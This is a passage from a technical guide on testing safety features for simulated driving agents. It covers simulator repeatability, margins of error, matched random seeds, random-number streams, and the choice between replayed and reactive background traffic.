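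Running the simulator in real time can also bias a comparison. By default, CARLA does not wait for the agent, so traffic keeps moving while the agent computes its next command. If a safety feature adds computation, its agent reacts later than the baseline, and the size of the delay depends on the researcher's hardware. That penalty might be fair in a real car, but a laboratory computer is a poor substitute for the car's own. Repeating the runs would not remove the bias, because the delay affects the same agent every time. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for each agent's command, however long it takes to compute.

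A small difference between runs can grow as the agent and the traffic respond to each other. Collisions produce much larger differences. Chance and colleagues sent cars and pedestrians along fixed paths through a T-junction in CARLA and repeated each test 1,000 times. When a car hit another car or a pedestrian, the paths of the cars involved immediately diverged between repetitions. The largest deviation in position across all their tests was 59 cm. In one test, a car hit a pedestrian after about six seconds, and a second car not involved in the crash began to deviate five seconds later. An early crash can therefore change the traffic an agent meets on the rest of its route, which makes any later collisions harder to interpret.

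### Can the right settings make CARLA repeatable?

According to CARLA's documentation, a simulation will have the same outcome on every run if the user runs it in synchronous mode with a fixed time step, switches synchronous mode on before loading the world, reloads the world before every repetition, and sends commands in batches, because an overloaded simulator can lose single ones. The Traffic Manager, which drives the background cars, also has a seed. According to CARLA (2020), setting it gives exactly the same traffic each time if conditions stay the same, but only in synchronous mode.

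Researchers should follow these instructions, but the measurements don't support relying on them. Chance and colleagues used synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and still found the 59 cm deviation. They also tried several Unreal Engine settings, including "Enable Enhanced Determinism", but none made a significant difference.

Limiting the load on the computer did help. Chance and colleagues required positions to agree to within 1 cm, because with a much looser limit a collision could be confused with a near miss. All their tests met that limit, with a worst case of 0.98 cm, once they kept processor load at or below 75% and discarded everything after a collision. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at high load but did not eliminate it. Tying the simulator to a single processor core gave only a 2% improvement.

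The 1 cm result from Chance and colleagues has limitations. By their formula, it is a standard deviation, so it can hide rare large errors. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 cm off and the rest are identical, the standard deviation is only about half a centimetre. Similarly, in their early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. Their cars also followed fixed paths with no driving agent in the loop. An agent that responds to what it sees could turn a centimetre's difference into a different decision. Discarding everything after the first collision works for checking whether the agent crashed, but leaves no way to compute a driving score for the whole route.

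Computer load should also be the same for both agents. Running several simulations on one computer saves time but increases its load. If the baseline has a computer to itself and the new agent shares one, the new agent's results may vary more.

Some simulators can repeat a run exactly. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim and found that the simulation was identical down to the last bit on their set-up, so any variation between runs came from the program controlling the robot. They used one version of the simulator on one type of graphics processor and never combined results from different versions. The same caution applies to Isaac Lab, where results can differ between types of hardware even if a scene contains only rigid objects, and repeatability is not guaranteed for cloth and other soft objects.

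The CARLA measurements by Osikowicz, Chance, Klingner and their colleagues all come from 0.9 versions of the simulator. CARLA has since reached version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. Those percentages could be higher or lower in the new version, so anyone using it needs new measurements.

### How large does a gain have to be?

Suppose one full test of an agent has a standard deviation of s points, and each agent gets n full tests. The 95% margin of error on the gap between the two averages is

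1.96 × s × √(2/n) ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

The table applies this to the LEAD estimates, treated here as standard deviations because LEAD does not say exactly what they measure. If they are differences between the highest and lowest scores, the margins would be smaller.

| Benchmark | Typical variation | Margin, 1 test per agent | Margin, 3 tests per agent | Margin, 10 tests per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
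| Bench2Drive | 1–2 | 2.8–5.5 | 1.6–3.2 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Longest6 v2 | 5–7 | 14–19 | 8–11 | 4.4–6.1 |
| Town13 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A gain smaller than the margin may be real, but the tests aren't enough to show it. For example, UniAD leads VAD by about 3.5 points in the published Bench2Drive scores. If the typical variation is near the top of LEAD's range, testing each agent once could produce that lead by chance. On Longest6 v2, one test of each agent isn't enough to show even a 10-point gain. Repeating the tests narrows the margin, but halving it takes four times as many tests.

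Repeated runs are still needed with a fixed seed if the simulator doesn't reproduce the run. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat every CARLA run as a separate random draw, even when two runs share a seed. They run each scenario with several seeds, pool the results, and calculate an uncertainty range from their spread. The range is narrow when an agent's behaviour is stable. For instance, their hand-written expert would not drive between two parked cars when the gap was below a certain width, and that width was the same with all three seeds.

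Researchers can measure the variation on their own set-up before starting the comparison, and the baseline is a good agent to use. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, then adding runs where the outcomes keep changing. The initial runs take about 25 hours if each lasts five minutes. If researchers randomly split the baseline's ten runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups shows how large an apparent gain the test can produce without the feature.

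## How do matched seeds work, and when do they fail?

Testing both agents on the same seeds can narrow the margin of error without extra tests. The researcher runs both agents on seed 1, then both on seed 2, and so on, and takes the difference between their results on each seed. Simulation specialists call this common random numbers, because both agents receive the same random draws.

Matched seeds work because seeds differ in difficulty. Suppose seed 1 produces light traffic, where the baseline scores 85 and the agent with the feature scores 88. Seed 2 produces a crowded junction, where they score 45 and 50. Each agent's score drops by about 40 points from seed 1 to seed 2, but the gap between the agents only changes from 3 to 5. If each agent had driven on a different seed, the difference in difficulty would have shifted that gap by about 40 points.

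### The variance of a difference

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Let X be the score of the agent with the feature on a randomly chosen seed, and Y the baseline's score. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the two agents tend to do well and badly on the same seeds. If each agent has its own seeds, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference X − Y is the sum of the two agents' variances. If they share seeds and the covariance is positive, the variance of the difference is smaller than that sum.

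Suppose each agent's score has a standard deviation of 20 points across seeds, so each variance is 400, and each agent drives on 50 seeds. With separate seeds, the standard error of the average gap is

√((400 + 400) / 50) = 4.0

Now let the agents share the 50 seeds, with a correlation of 0.75 between their scores. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or 0.75 × 20 × 20 = 300, and the standard error is

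√((400 + 400 − 2 × 300) / 50) = 2.0

Sharing seeds cuts the 95% margin of error from 7.8 points to 3.9, so a measured gain of 5 points would be fairly convincing with shared seeds but inconclusive with separate ones. To get the same precision with separate seeds, each agent would need 200 runs instead of 50.

When the two standard deviations are equal, sharing seeds gives the same precision as 1 / (1 − ρ) times as many runs with independent seeds, where ρ is the correlation.

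| Correlation between the agents' scores | Standard error with 50 shared seeds | Separate-seed runs per agent for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.9 | 33 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 5,000 |

Sharing seeds helps less if the standard deviations differ. If the feature makes the agent steadier, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, a correlation of 0.75 cuts the variance of the difference from 500 to 200. Sharing seeds then gives the same precision as 2.5 times as many runs with independent seeds, instead of four times as many.

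When comparing collision rates, how much shared seeds reduce the number of runs needed depends on whether the feature causes crashes as well as preventing them. Suppose the baseline crashes on 12% of seeds and the agent with the feature on 8%. With separate seeds, the variance of the difference is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.179 per pair of runs. If the feature only prevents crashes, both agents crash on 8% of the shared seeds and the baseline alone crashes on another 4%. The variance is then 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.038, so separate seeds would need nearly five times as many runs for the same precision. But the feature might instead prevent crashes on 8% of seeds and cause new ones on 4%. The gap is still 4 points, but the variance is 0.118, so separate seeds would need only 1.5 times as many runs.

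### Precise results from the wrong seeds

Sharing seeds narrows the error but does not make an unrepresentative set of seeds representative. If most of the 50 seeds happen to produce light traffic, both agents drive mostly in light traffic, and the researcher gets a precise estimate of the feature's effect in those conditions.

If the researcher draws the seeds at random before testing, the standard error accounts for chance variation in which seeds are drawn. It does not account for the bias from keeping seeds because the feature did well on them, or from testing on seeds used repeatedly to tune the feature.

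Matched seeds also don't make either agent's average more certain. In the example, each average has a standard error of 20 / √50 = 2.8 points whether or not the agents drove on the same seeds. Easy seeds raise both averages and leave the gap about right. A paper that reports scores of 70 and 65 from shared seeds may therefore have good evidence for the 5-point gap but weaker evidence for the 70. A later comparison between that 70 and a new agent's score on other seeds doesn't benefit from the original pairing.

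### When is the covariance positive?

The covariance in the formula need not be positive. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) gives conditions, mostly for simulations of queues, under which sharing random numbers must reduce the variance.

One condition is that both systems respond to the random numbers in the same direction, which mathematicians call monotonicity. In a queue with one server,

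departure of customer n = service time of customer n + max(arrival of customer n, departure of customer n − 1)

A longer service time or a later arrival can delay a departure but never make it earlier. If two versions of the queue share a random draw that makes one service slow, customers in each version leave later or at the same time. The departure times in the two versions therefore tend to rise and fall together.

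The draws also have to be synchronised, meaning that both systems use each random number for the same purpose. They are not synchronised if one simulation uses a number for an arrival and the other uses it for a service time. Simulation textbooks advise keeping a separate stream of random numbers for each type of event. Glasserman and Yao show that, for their class of systems, this works better than any reshuffling of the numbers once the two systems are similar enough.

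Their advice is to "look at what happens when events change order". In one of their examples, two kinds of customer join the same queue, and if the first kind arrives sooner, the second kind waits longer. Shared random numbers may then increase the variance, especially in a comparison of the first kind's departures in one system with the second kind's in the other.

*On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979) reports this kind of failure in a typical inventory model, which simulates a business restocking its goods. When the policies being compared shared random numbers, their results became negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the estimated difference between them. Giving each random input its own stream, shared across the policies, usually reduced the variance most, but not always.

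Driving is very different from a single queue. A change in the order of events, such as a crossing car reaching a junction before the agent instead of after it, can determine whether they collide. If the crossing car arrives half a second later, it may miss a fast agent but hit a slow one.

The covariance is probably still positive in most driving tests, because heavy traffic and hidden pedestrians make a run harder for almost any agent. But it could be negative. Suppose that on some seeds the traffic at a junction is dense and slow, and the baseline forces its way in and crashes while the agent with the feature waits. On other seeds the traffic is sparse and fast, and the baseline crosses safely in a large gap while the agent with the feature hesitates halfway and gets hit. Each agent does well on the seeds where the other does badly, so the covariance is negative. If the correlation were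 −0.5, sharing seeds would raise the standard error of the estimated gap from 4.0 to 4.9, though the estimate would still be right on average.

A pilot test can reveal such a problem. The researcher runs both agents on 20 shared seeds and checks whether the variance of the 20 differences in their results is smaller than the sum of the agents' two variances. With only 20 pairs, the estimate will be rough. A true correlation of 0.75 could easily show up as anything from 0.46 to 0.90, which would imply that separate seeds need anywhere from two to ten times as many runs as shared seeds for the same precision.

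### A large benefit in an economic simulator

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of matching seeds in TaxAI, a simulator in which a government program learns a tax policy for 100 simulated households. Sharma trained governments for three goals (raising GDP, reducing inequality, and a mixture of the two), using the same 22 seeds with and without the option to pay a universal basic income. The correlations between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for GDP and wealth inequality.

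The table shows the estimated effects of the basic income under the mixed goal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, runs treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
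| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

Three of the four paired intervals exclude zero, though the one for income inequality only just does, and none of the independent intervals do. Of the 12 effects Sharma reports across all three goals, four have paired intervals that exclude zero and none have independent intervals that do. For wealth inequality under the mixed goal, pairing made the interval 4.6 times narrower, which would take about 21 times as many runs to achieve without pairing.

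Both columns of intervals come from the same runs, so the estimated effects are identical. A researcher who matches seeds but analyses the two sets of results as if they were unrelated therefore loses the benefit of matching.

These correlations may not carry over to driving. In Sharma's experiment, the seed controlled the training as well as the test. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few broad tax policies the government learned, and that adding a basic income changed that policy only slightly. A researcher who tests two finished driving agents on shared seeds matches the traffic but not the training. Sharma's outcomes are also averages over many households and a long period, whereas a crash can depend on half a second. Sharma tested only one simulator and one kind of intervention, and leaves open whether pairing is useful more widely.

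### Why can the same seed give different traffic?

CARLA runs can diverge even with everything fixed, because of the simulator's physics and game engine. Two agents can also meet different traffic in a fully deterministic simulator.

A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and the simulator draws the next one whenever it makes a random decision. If the whole simulation uses one generator, an extra draw in one agent's run shifts every later draw in that run by one place.

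Suppose a simulation has two background cars. Car A is driving near the agent, and car B is waiting in a side road some distance ahead. Car B pulls out if its random number is below 0.3. The seed produces the random numbers 0.62, 0.15, 0.91, and so on.

| Draw | Baseline's run | Run of the agent with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Car A chooses its speed | Car A chooses its speed |
| 0.15 | Car A has to brake, and draws a reaction time | Car B draws, and pulls out |
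| 0.91 | Car B draws, and waits | The next decision in the simulation |

The researcher gives both agents the same seed. The baseline cuts in close to car A, which has to brake, so the simulator draws a random number to set car A's reaction time. The agent with the feature keeps its distance, so car A doesn't brake and the simulator skips that draw. This shifts the later draws, so car B gets 0.15 instead of 0.91 and pulls out in front of the safer agent. Only the agent with the feature meets this hazard, even though nothing on the road connects the two cars.

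Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in simulations of disease. Their program first draws a number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected. If so, it draws another for the incubation period, and person 2 gets the third number in the list. If a vaccine protects person 1, there is no incubation period to draw and person 2 gets the second number. Person 2's place in the list is

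K = 2 + I

where I is 1 if person 1 becomes infected and 0 if not. Person 2's infection now depends on person 1's, even though the model contains no contact between them. In the driving example, I would be 1 if car A brakes.

Users of SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, have run into this too. In *Different vehicle behavior in same surroundings*, one user asked about two scenarios, one with 10 simulated cars and the other with 20. Jakob replied that SUMO's standard driver model has random components, so vehicles behave differently when the number or order of random draws changes.

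The agent's own program can also cause the shift. Some agents choose their actions partly at random. If such an agent draws its random numbers from the same generator that controls the traffic, any change in how often it draws will change the traffic from then on. Giving the agent its own generator prevents this.

Shifted draws weaken the correlation between matched runs, but they leave the average gap over many seeds unbiased, because each run is still a fair sample of the traffic that the simulator's settings produce. Buffalo and colleagues warn that the correlation will be weak or absent at best, and that it may even turn negative. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because two runs are identical until the first extra draw. In the disease simulations described below, results from a single shared generator were still clearly correlated. A short driving scenario should keep more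 of the correlation than a long route, because the runs have less time to diverge.

Shifted draws also make individual pairs unreliable evidence. If the baseline crashes on seed 17 and the agent with the feature does not, the feature may have prevented the crash, or a shifted draw may have removed the other car.

### A separate draw for every decision

Using several random number generators partly solves this problem. According to SUMO's *Randomness*, the simulator has separate generators for loading vehicles, random traffic flows, driving behaviour and on-board devices, so that loading a new vehicle doesn't change how earlier ones behave. This would not have helped in the two-car example if car A's reaction time and car B's decision to pull out both counted as driving behaviour and came from the same generator.

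In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues describe Starsim, their framework for simulating disease. Starsim uses a separate random number generator for each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected or how long the incubation lasts. It calculates each generator's starting point from the overall seed and the name of the decision.

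At every time step, the program resets each random number generator and advances it by an amount that depends only on the step number. The generator for infections is therefore in the same state at step 100 in both simulations, whatever happened earlier in either run.

The program then calls each generator at most once per step and draws a whole row of numbers. Each simulated person has a fixed position in the row, which Klein and colleagues call a slot. If the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 face a decision, the program draws 22 numbers and uses the 1st, 6th and 22nd. It discards the other 19, but no one's number depends on who else needed one.

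The program uses a parent's slot to draw a slot for each newborn. If newborns took the next free slot, that slot could differ between the two simulations, because one may have had more births than the other. Two children occasionally get the same slot and therefore the same random numbers. For an event that involves two people, such as one infecting the other, the program combines a random number from each of them.

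Klein and colleagues tested the method on a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, using 100,000 simulated people and 250 seeds. They compared it with the usual practice of sharing the seed but using a single generator. When 10% of women received the treatment, the new method cut the standard error for maternal deaths by a factor of 6.2, equivalent to doing 38 times as many runs. When 90% received it, the gain was only threefold. A small intervention leaves most of the two simulations identical, so more of the noise cancels. By the same reasoning, the method should help more when testing a safety feature that rarely changes what the car does than one that changes it constantly.

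The advantage also shrank over time when the simulated people could affect each other. In a model of HIV prevention, the method cut the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after five years, 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50, by which time the intervention had affected most of the population. The advantage probably also shrinks over a long drive, as the effects of the agents' different actions spread through the traffic.

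With a single random number generator, many of the paired HIV simulations appeared to show that prevention had increased infections. Very few did with the new method, and those few were real results of the model, in which preventing one infection had set off a chain of events that led to others. The driving equivalent would be a pair in which only the agent with the feature crashes. If the draws are aligned, the researcher can trace that crash to something the agent did.

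Klein and colleagues designed the method for disease models and did not test it on traffic. Translated to a driving simulator, it might look like this:

| Disease model | Driving simulator |
|---|---|
| One generator for "does this person become infected?" | One generator for "does this driver pull out?", and others for lane changes, reaction times and the appearance of new cars |
| Reset every generator at each time step | The same |
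| A fixed slot for each person | A fixed slot for each background car |
| A newborn's slot depends on the parent | A new car's slot depends on where it enters and how many cars have entered there before |
| A number for each pair of people | A number for each pair of cars that meet |

In the two-car example, car B would now take its number from its own slot in the pull-out generator. It would get the same number in both runs and make the same choice, whether or not car A braked. Car A's reaction time would come from a different generator, and in the second run the simulator would never use it.

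Timing is still a problem. If the agent with the feature drives more slowly, it may reach car B's junction 20 steps later than the baseline did, and car B will use the random numbers for a different step. Buffalo and colleagues avoid this by attaching each number to an event. Their program calculates the number directly from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2", so timing affects the number only if the label includes it. A driving simulator could use the label "car B's first chance to pull out in front of the agent".

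Someone has to decide when events in two simulations count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient whose clinic appointment is with a different nurse in each simulation. The random number stays the same if it is assigned to the appointment, but changes if it is assigned to the patient and nurse together. Both choices are reasonable, but they suit slightly different questions. The same issue arises in driving when a slower agent reaches the junction after car B has gone and meets car C instead.

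Adding any of this to an existing simulator requires changing its code, which Klein and colleagues list as one of the drawbacks. A researcher who can't change the code can still randomly choose the background cars' starting positions, preferred speeds and driving styles before the run and save them with the scenario. This fixes the starting traffic but not the random decisions that drivers make during the run.

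### Two simulators whose seeds did not fix the test

In some simulators, the seed doesn't fully control even the starting conditions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found this in both MetaDrive and Bullet Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning methods.

Osikowicz and colleagues could use MetaDrive's seed to vary both the road and the starting traffic. But MetaDrive can also draw new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario number. Two agents given the same scenario number then get the same road with different cars on it. Tetteh and Fleming also found that a simulator reused for several runs kept some of its state between them, so earlier runs could affect later results. They kept the traffic fixed and started a new simulator for every run. When they repeated five runs this way, they got identical rewards, safety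 costs and run lengths.

Tetteh and Fleming tested their agents on scenarios numbered 10,000 to 10,049, which appear to fall outside the training pool of 10,000 scenarios numbered from zero. However, the evaluation procedure divided each number by 10,000 and used the remainder, so the agents drove scenarios 0 to 49, which were in the training pool. Both agents drove the same scenarios, so the comparison between them is still fair, but Tetteh and Fleming limit their conclusions to scenarios from the training pool.

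Bullet Safety-Gym has no working way to set the seed. Tetteh and Fleming used a task in which a car has to reach a goal while avoiding eight puddles and a moving box. Asking for the same seed twice did not produce the same starting situation, so they treated the runs as unpaired and used 200 for each trained agent, compared with 50 in MetaDrive.

If they had matched the runs by seed number anyway, the correlation between paired runs would have been close to zero and the standard error about the same as with separate seeds. The estimate of the average gap would have been no worse, but any statement about what the feature did on a particular seed, such as seed 17, would have been meaningless.

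### Checking that the seeds matched

The simplest check is to save the state of the simulation after each reset, before the agent acts, and compare the two agents' records for every seed. The record should include the road, the weather, the agent's own car, the type, position and speed of every background car, and the settings that govern how the background drivers behave. In a fully repeatable simulator, the records should be identical. Small physical differences are normal in CARLA, but a missing car indicates a problem with the matching.

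Two scenes can have the same number of cars in different places, so the comparison should include each car's position. MetaDrive's *Environments* documentation offers a starting point, with code that lists the background vehicles after a reset. It also shows that MetaDrive can vary the lane width and the model of the car under test, so the comparison should include those too. The comparison should use the moment after the reset because, by default, MetaDrive's background cars stand still until the agent's car comes near. A slower agent therefore sets them moving later, even if the seeds match.

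Different seeds should also produce different records. SUMO always uses the seed 23423 unless the user changes it, so ten "repeats" with the default settings are the same run ten times. Its "random" option takes the seed from the computer's clock, so two agents tested one after the other will get different draws. In CARLA, the Traffic Manager's seed and synchronous mode are separate from the simulator's own settings, which is easy to forget. The example code in CARLA's *Traffic manager* tutorial sets both.

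To find out whether earlier runs affect later ones, the researcher can repeat a few seeds in a different order and compare the results.

Random draws can shift later in a run even when the starting conditions match. One way to detect this is to follow a background car that is too far away for either agent to have influenced it. If the simulator is repeatable and that car behaves differently in the two runs, the draws have probably shifted. Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo test, which in their field means adding a vaccine that has no effect. The driving equivalent is to compare the baseline with a copy of itself that also computes the safety feature but ignores the result. If the simulator is repeatable and the two runs differ, the feature's code is disturbing the test. A perfect match is less conclusive, because a working feature changes how the agent drives, which can trigger extra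 draws that the placebo does not.

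## What counts as the same conditions when traffic reacts to the agent?

Suppose an agent with the safety feature and a baseline agent without it start in identical traffic, and each background driver uses the same random numbers in both runs. Three seconds in, the agent with the feature brakes for a car that might pull out, and the baseline doesn't. The car behind the braking agent slows down too, leaving a gap that a van moves into, and the baseline never meets that van. The two agents are now driving in different traffic, even though the researcher set everything up correctly.

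Let x_t be the positions and speeds of the other road users at step t, e_t those of the agent's car, and u_t the random draws. In reactive traffic,

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, e_t, u_t)

where f is the rule by which the other road users behave. Once the agents act differently, e_t differs, and so does all the traffic that depends on it. In log replay, the other cars repeat movements r recorded on a real road, and the agent's car drops out of the equation:

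x_{t+1} = r_{t+1}

"The same conditions" can therefore mean at least three things.

| What the test holds equal | What happens once the agents act differently |
|---|---|
| The recorded movements of the other cars | The traffic stays identical, because it ignores both agents |
| The starting state, the random draws and the rule | The traffic diverges, but only because of what the agents did |
| The rule alone | The traffic differed from the start, and is alike only on average |

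A fair comparison needs at least the same rule for how traffic reacts and the same way of generating starting states. Using identical starting states and random draws usually makes the comparison more precise. Whether to also fix the traffic's movements is disputed.

### The case for log replay

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, train a model that predicts the path its own car should take. They train it with reactive traffic but test it with log replay to "eliminate this confounding variable", by which they mean the quality of the model that moves the other cars. A poor traffic model, rather than the agent, may cause a crash. Log replay also has no random draws, so any laboratory with the recordings can reproduce the traffic exactly.

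If both agents face the same traffic model, its faults are not strictly a confounder, because they don't differ between the arms. But Yadav and Meisen train their traffic model jointly with the driving model. If they had tested each version in the traffic its own network predicted, the traffic would have followed a different rule for each version, and the worry about confounding would have been justified. Using one frozen traffic model for every version would also have avoided this problem.

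The same paper gives a good argument against replay. Because the other cars ignore the agent, it can learn to wait passively for a gap that the recording guarantees. Yadav and Meisen make this point about training, but it applies to testing too. The human driver who made the recording may have negotiated that gap, while a passive agent gets it without negotiating.

### What replay did to four agents

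*AETHER* measured the effect of replay directly. It rebuilds real recorded scenes so that an agent can drive through them and see realistic camera images. Each of four agents drove 55 scenes from three slightly different starting states, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. A few runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of episodes. Each episode lasted at most 12 seconds.

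In the reactive version, each recorded car keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks its way. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and s* is the desired gap, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in. Suppose a car travelling at its desired speed of 10 m/s is 20 metres behind an agent that has slowed to 7 m/s. With *AETHER*'s settings, the desired gap is 20.6 metres, so the car brakes at about 2 m/s². A replayed car would continue at 10 m/s and hit the agent 6.7 seconds later.

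The table shows the number of episodes with each kind of collision. *AETHER* counts a collision as the agent's fault unless the agent's car was standing still or a faster car hit it from behind.

| Agent | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
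| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the agent's fault. Under replay, 98% of these were rear-end collisions, and the agent had braked hard in the preceding two seconds in only 6%. Often the agent had driven more slowly than the human in the recording. In one episode, a replayed car ran into the back of UniAD after 5.75 seconds. In the reactive version of the same episode, that car braked and avoided the collision.

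This is a problem for testing safety features under replay, because many of them slow the agent down. Such a feature could prevent real crashes and still appear harmful, because the agent falls behind where the human driver was in the recording and the replayed cars drive into it.

*AETHER* also says in its abstract that replay undercounts the collisions an agent causes. At-fault collisions rose from 113 under replay to 139 with reactive traffic, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so the rise may be chance. Parts of the set-up could also have contributed. A collision ends the episode, so a rear-end collision under replay leaves the agent less time to cause one itself. The reactive version also adds cars when few are moving near the agent.

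The four agents ranked in the same order by overall score in both versions, although neighbouring agents were too close to separate. The order was probably stable partly because the score penalises an agent for hitting another vehicle only if the agent was at fault. When collisions are counted regardless of fault, VAD had the fewest under replay (70, compared with 78 to 82 for the others) and the most in reactive traffic (46, compared with 29 to 40). Its lead under replay was small enough to be chance, but a researcher who counted every crash could easily have picked the wrong agent.

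Counting only at-fault collisions can miss collisions that the safety feature causes. If the feature makes the agent brake for no reason and a faster car hits it from behind, *AETHER*'s rule does not count the collision against the agent. It is better to report both total and at-fault collisions, and to use traffic that can brake.

*AETHER* did not test whether its reactive traffic resembles real driving, and its cars never change lanes to get around the agent. Still, the choice of traffic matters. Switching to a few rule-following cars changed the outcome of about half the episodes, compared with 5% to 6% when nothing changed between runs.

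### Does the ranking depend on the traffic model?

Giving both agents the same reactive traffic makes the comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving recordings. It replaces the benchmark's Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic with a model that learned from data how cars move. Only the cars most relevant to the agent react, and the rest replay the recording.

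The table gives scores out of 100 on an ordinary and a hard set of scenarios.

| Agent | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, learned | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (trained) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (trained) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the ordinary scenarios, PDM-Closed scores higher than Diffusion-Planner in both kinds of traffic. On the hard ones, changing the kind of traffic takes it from 6 points ahead to 8 points behind. The scores come without margins of error, but that is a large change.

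Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based agents had been taking advantage of IDM's simple behaviour. This is plausible, because PDM-Closed chooses among plans that it generates with the IDM formula, and the cars in IDM traffic follow the same formula. The trained agents may have had a similar advantage in the learned traffic. The scores in the bottom row mostly depend on whether the other cars do what they did in the recording, because the recorded human can't react to anything. Those scores are bound to be high in the partly replayed traffic. The score of 68.8 is therefore weaker evidence that IDM traffic is unrealistic than it looks, even though people don't usually drive that badly.

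*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of five agents in eight kinds of traffic. One agent, PPO, learned by self-play, with copies of the same program driving every car during training. The table compares PPO with PDM-Closed on 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios from Waymo's recordings.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 |
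| Copies of PPO | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| SMART, which imitates recorded drivers | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Mixture of the last three | 51.6 | 55.4 |

PPO and PDM-Closed each lead in four of the eight kinds of traffic. PPO's scores varied by only about 0.4 to 1.6 points between training runs, so most of these leads are probably real. PPO's four leads are less independent than they look, because a single network produced all four kinds of traffic, and that network learned by self-play, as PPO did. On another 1,000 scenarios, chosen for their high level of interaction, PPO beat PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic. The choice of scenarios can therefore matter even more than the traffic model.

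An agent can also get used to particular traffic through self-play. PPO almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but its at-fault rate was about ten times as high in IDM traffic, and training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap. If only one of two agents trained in the test's traffic, comparing them has the same problem as testing them in a town where only one of them trained.

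A researcher can check whether a safety feature's gain depends on the traffic model by repeating the comparison in a second kind of traffic. A smaller gain may still be useful, but if the gain becomes a loss, the feature may only be helping the agent exploit one traffic model.

### Traffic that the agent itself caused

Matched agents can end up in different traffic. Correcting for this difference afterwards, for instance by comparing only runs in which the traffic around the agent was similar, can remove a real safety gain.

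In the earlier example, a useless feature seemed to cut collisions from 9% to 5% because the baseline drove in dense traffic in 70% of its runs and the agent with the feature did so in only 30%. Comparing runs with the same traffic density correctly made that gain disappear.

The same numbers could also come from an experiment in which every run starts in the same traffic and the researcher records how dense it is ten seconds later. The baseline forces its way into junctions, crossing cars brake, and a queue forms around it in 70% of runs. The agent with the feature waits its turn and ends up in a queue in only 30%. Comparing runs with the same recorded density again gives an effect of zero, but this time that is wrong, because the feature prevented four collisions in every 100 runs by preventing queues.

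The collision data are identical in the two stories, but the cause of the traffic density differs. Density is a confounder if it was set before the agent acted and differed between the arms, but it is part of how the feature works if the agent's actions caused it.

In statistics, a post-treatment variable is one that the treatment can change. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) uses the term "overadjustment bias" for controlling for a step on the causal path from exposure to outcome, and the queue is such a step here. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often do this without realising it. Their typical examples are controlling for the variable in a statistical model, dropping observations because of it, and analysing a subset defined by it. In a driving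 test, a researcher might control for the number of cars the agent met, drop the runs in which it got stuck, or look only at the close calls.

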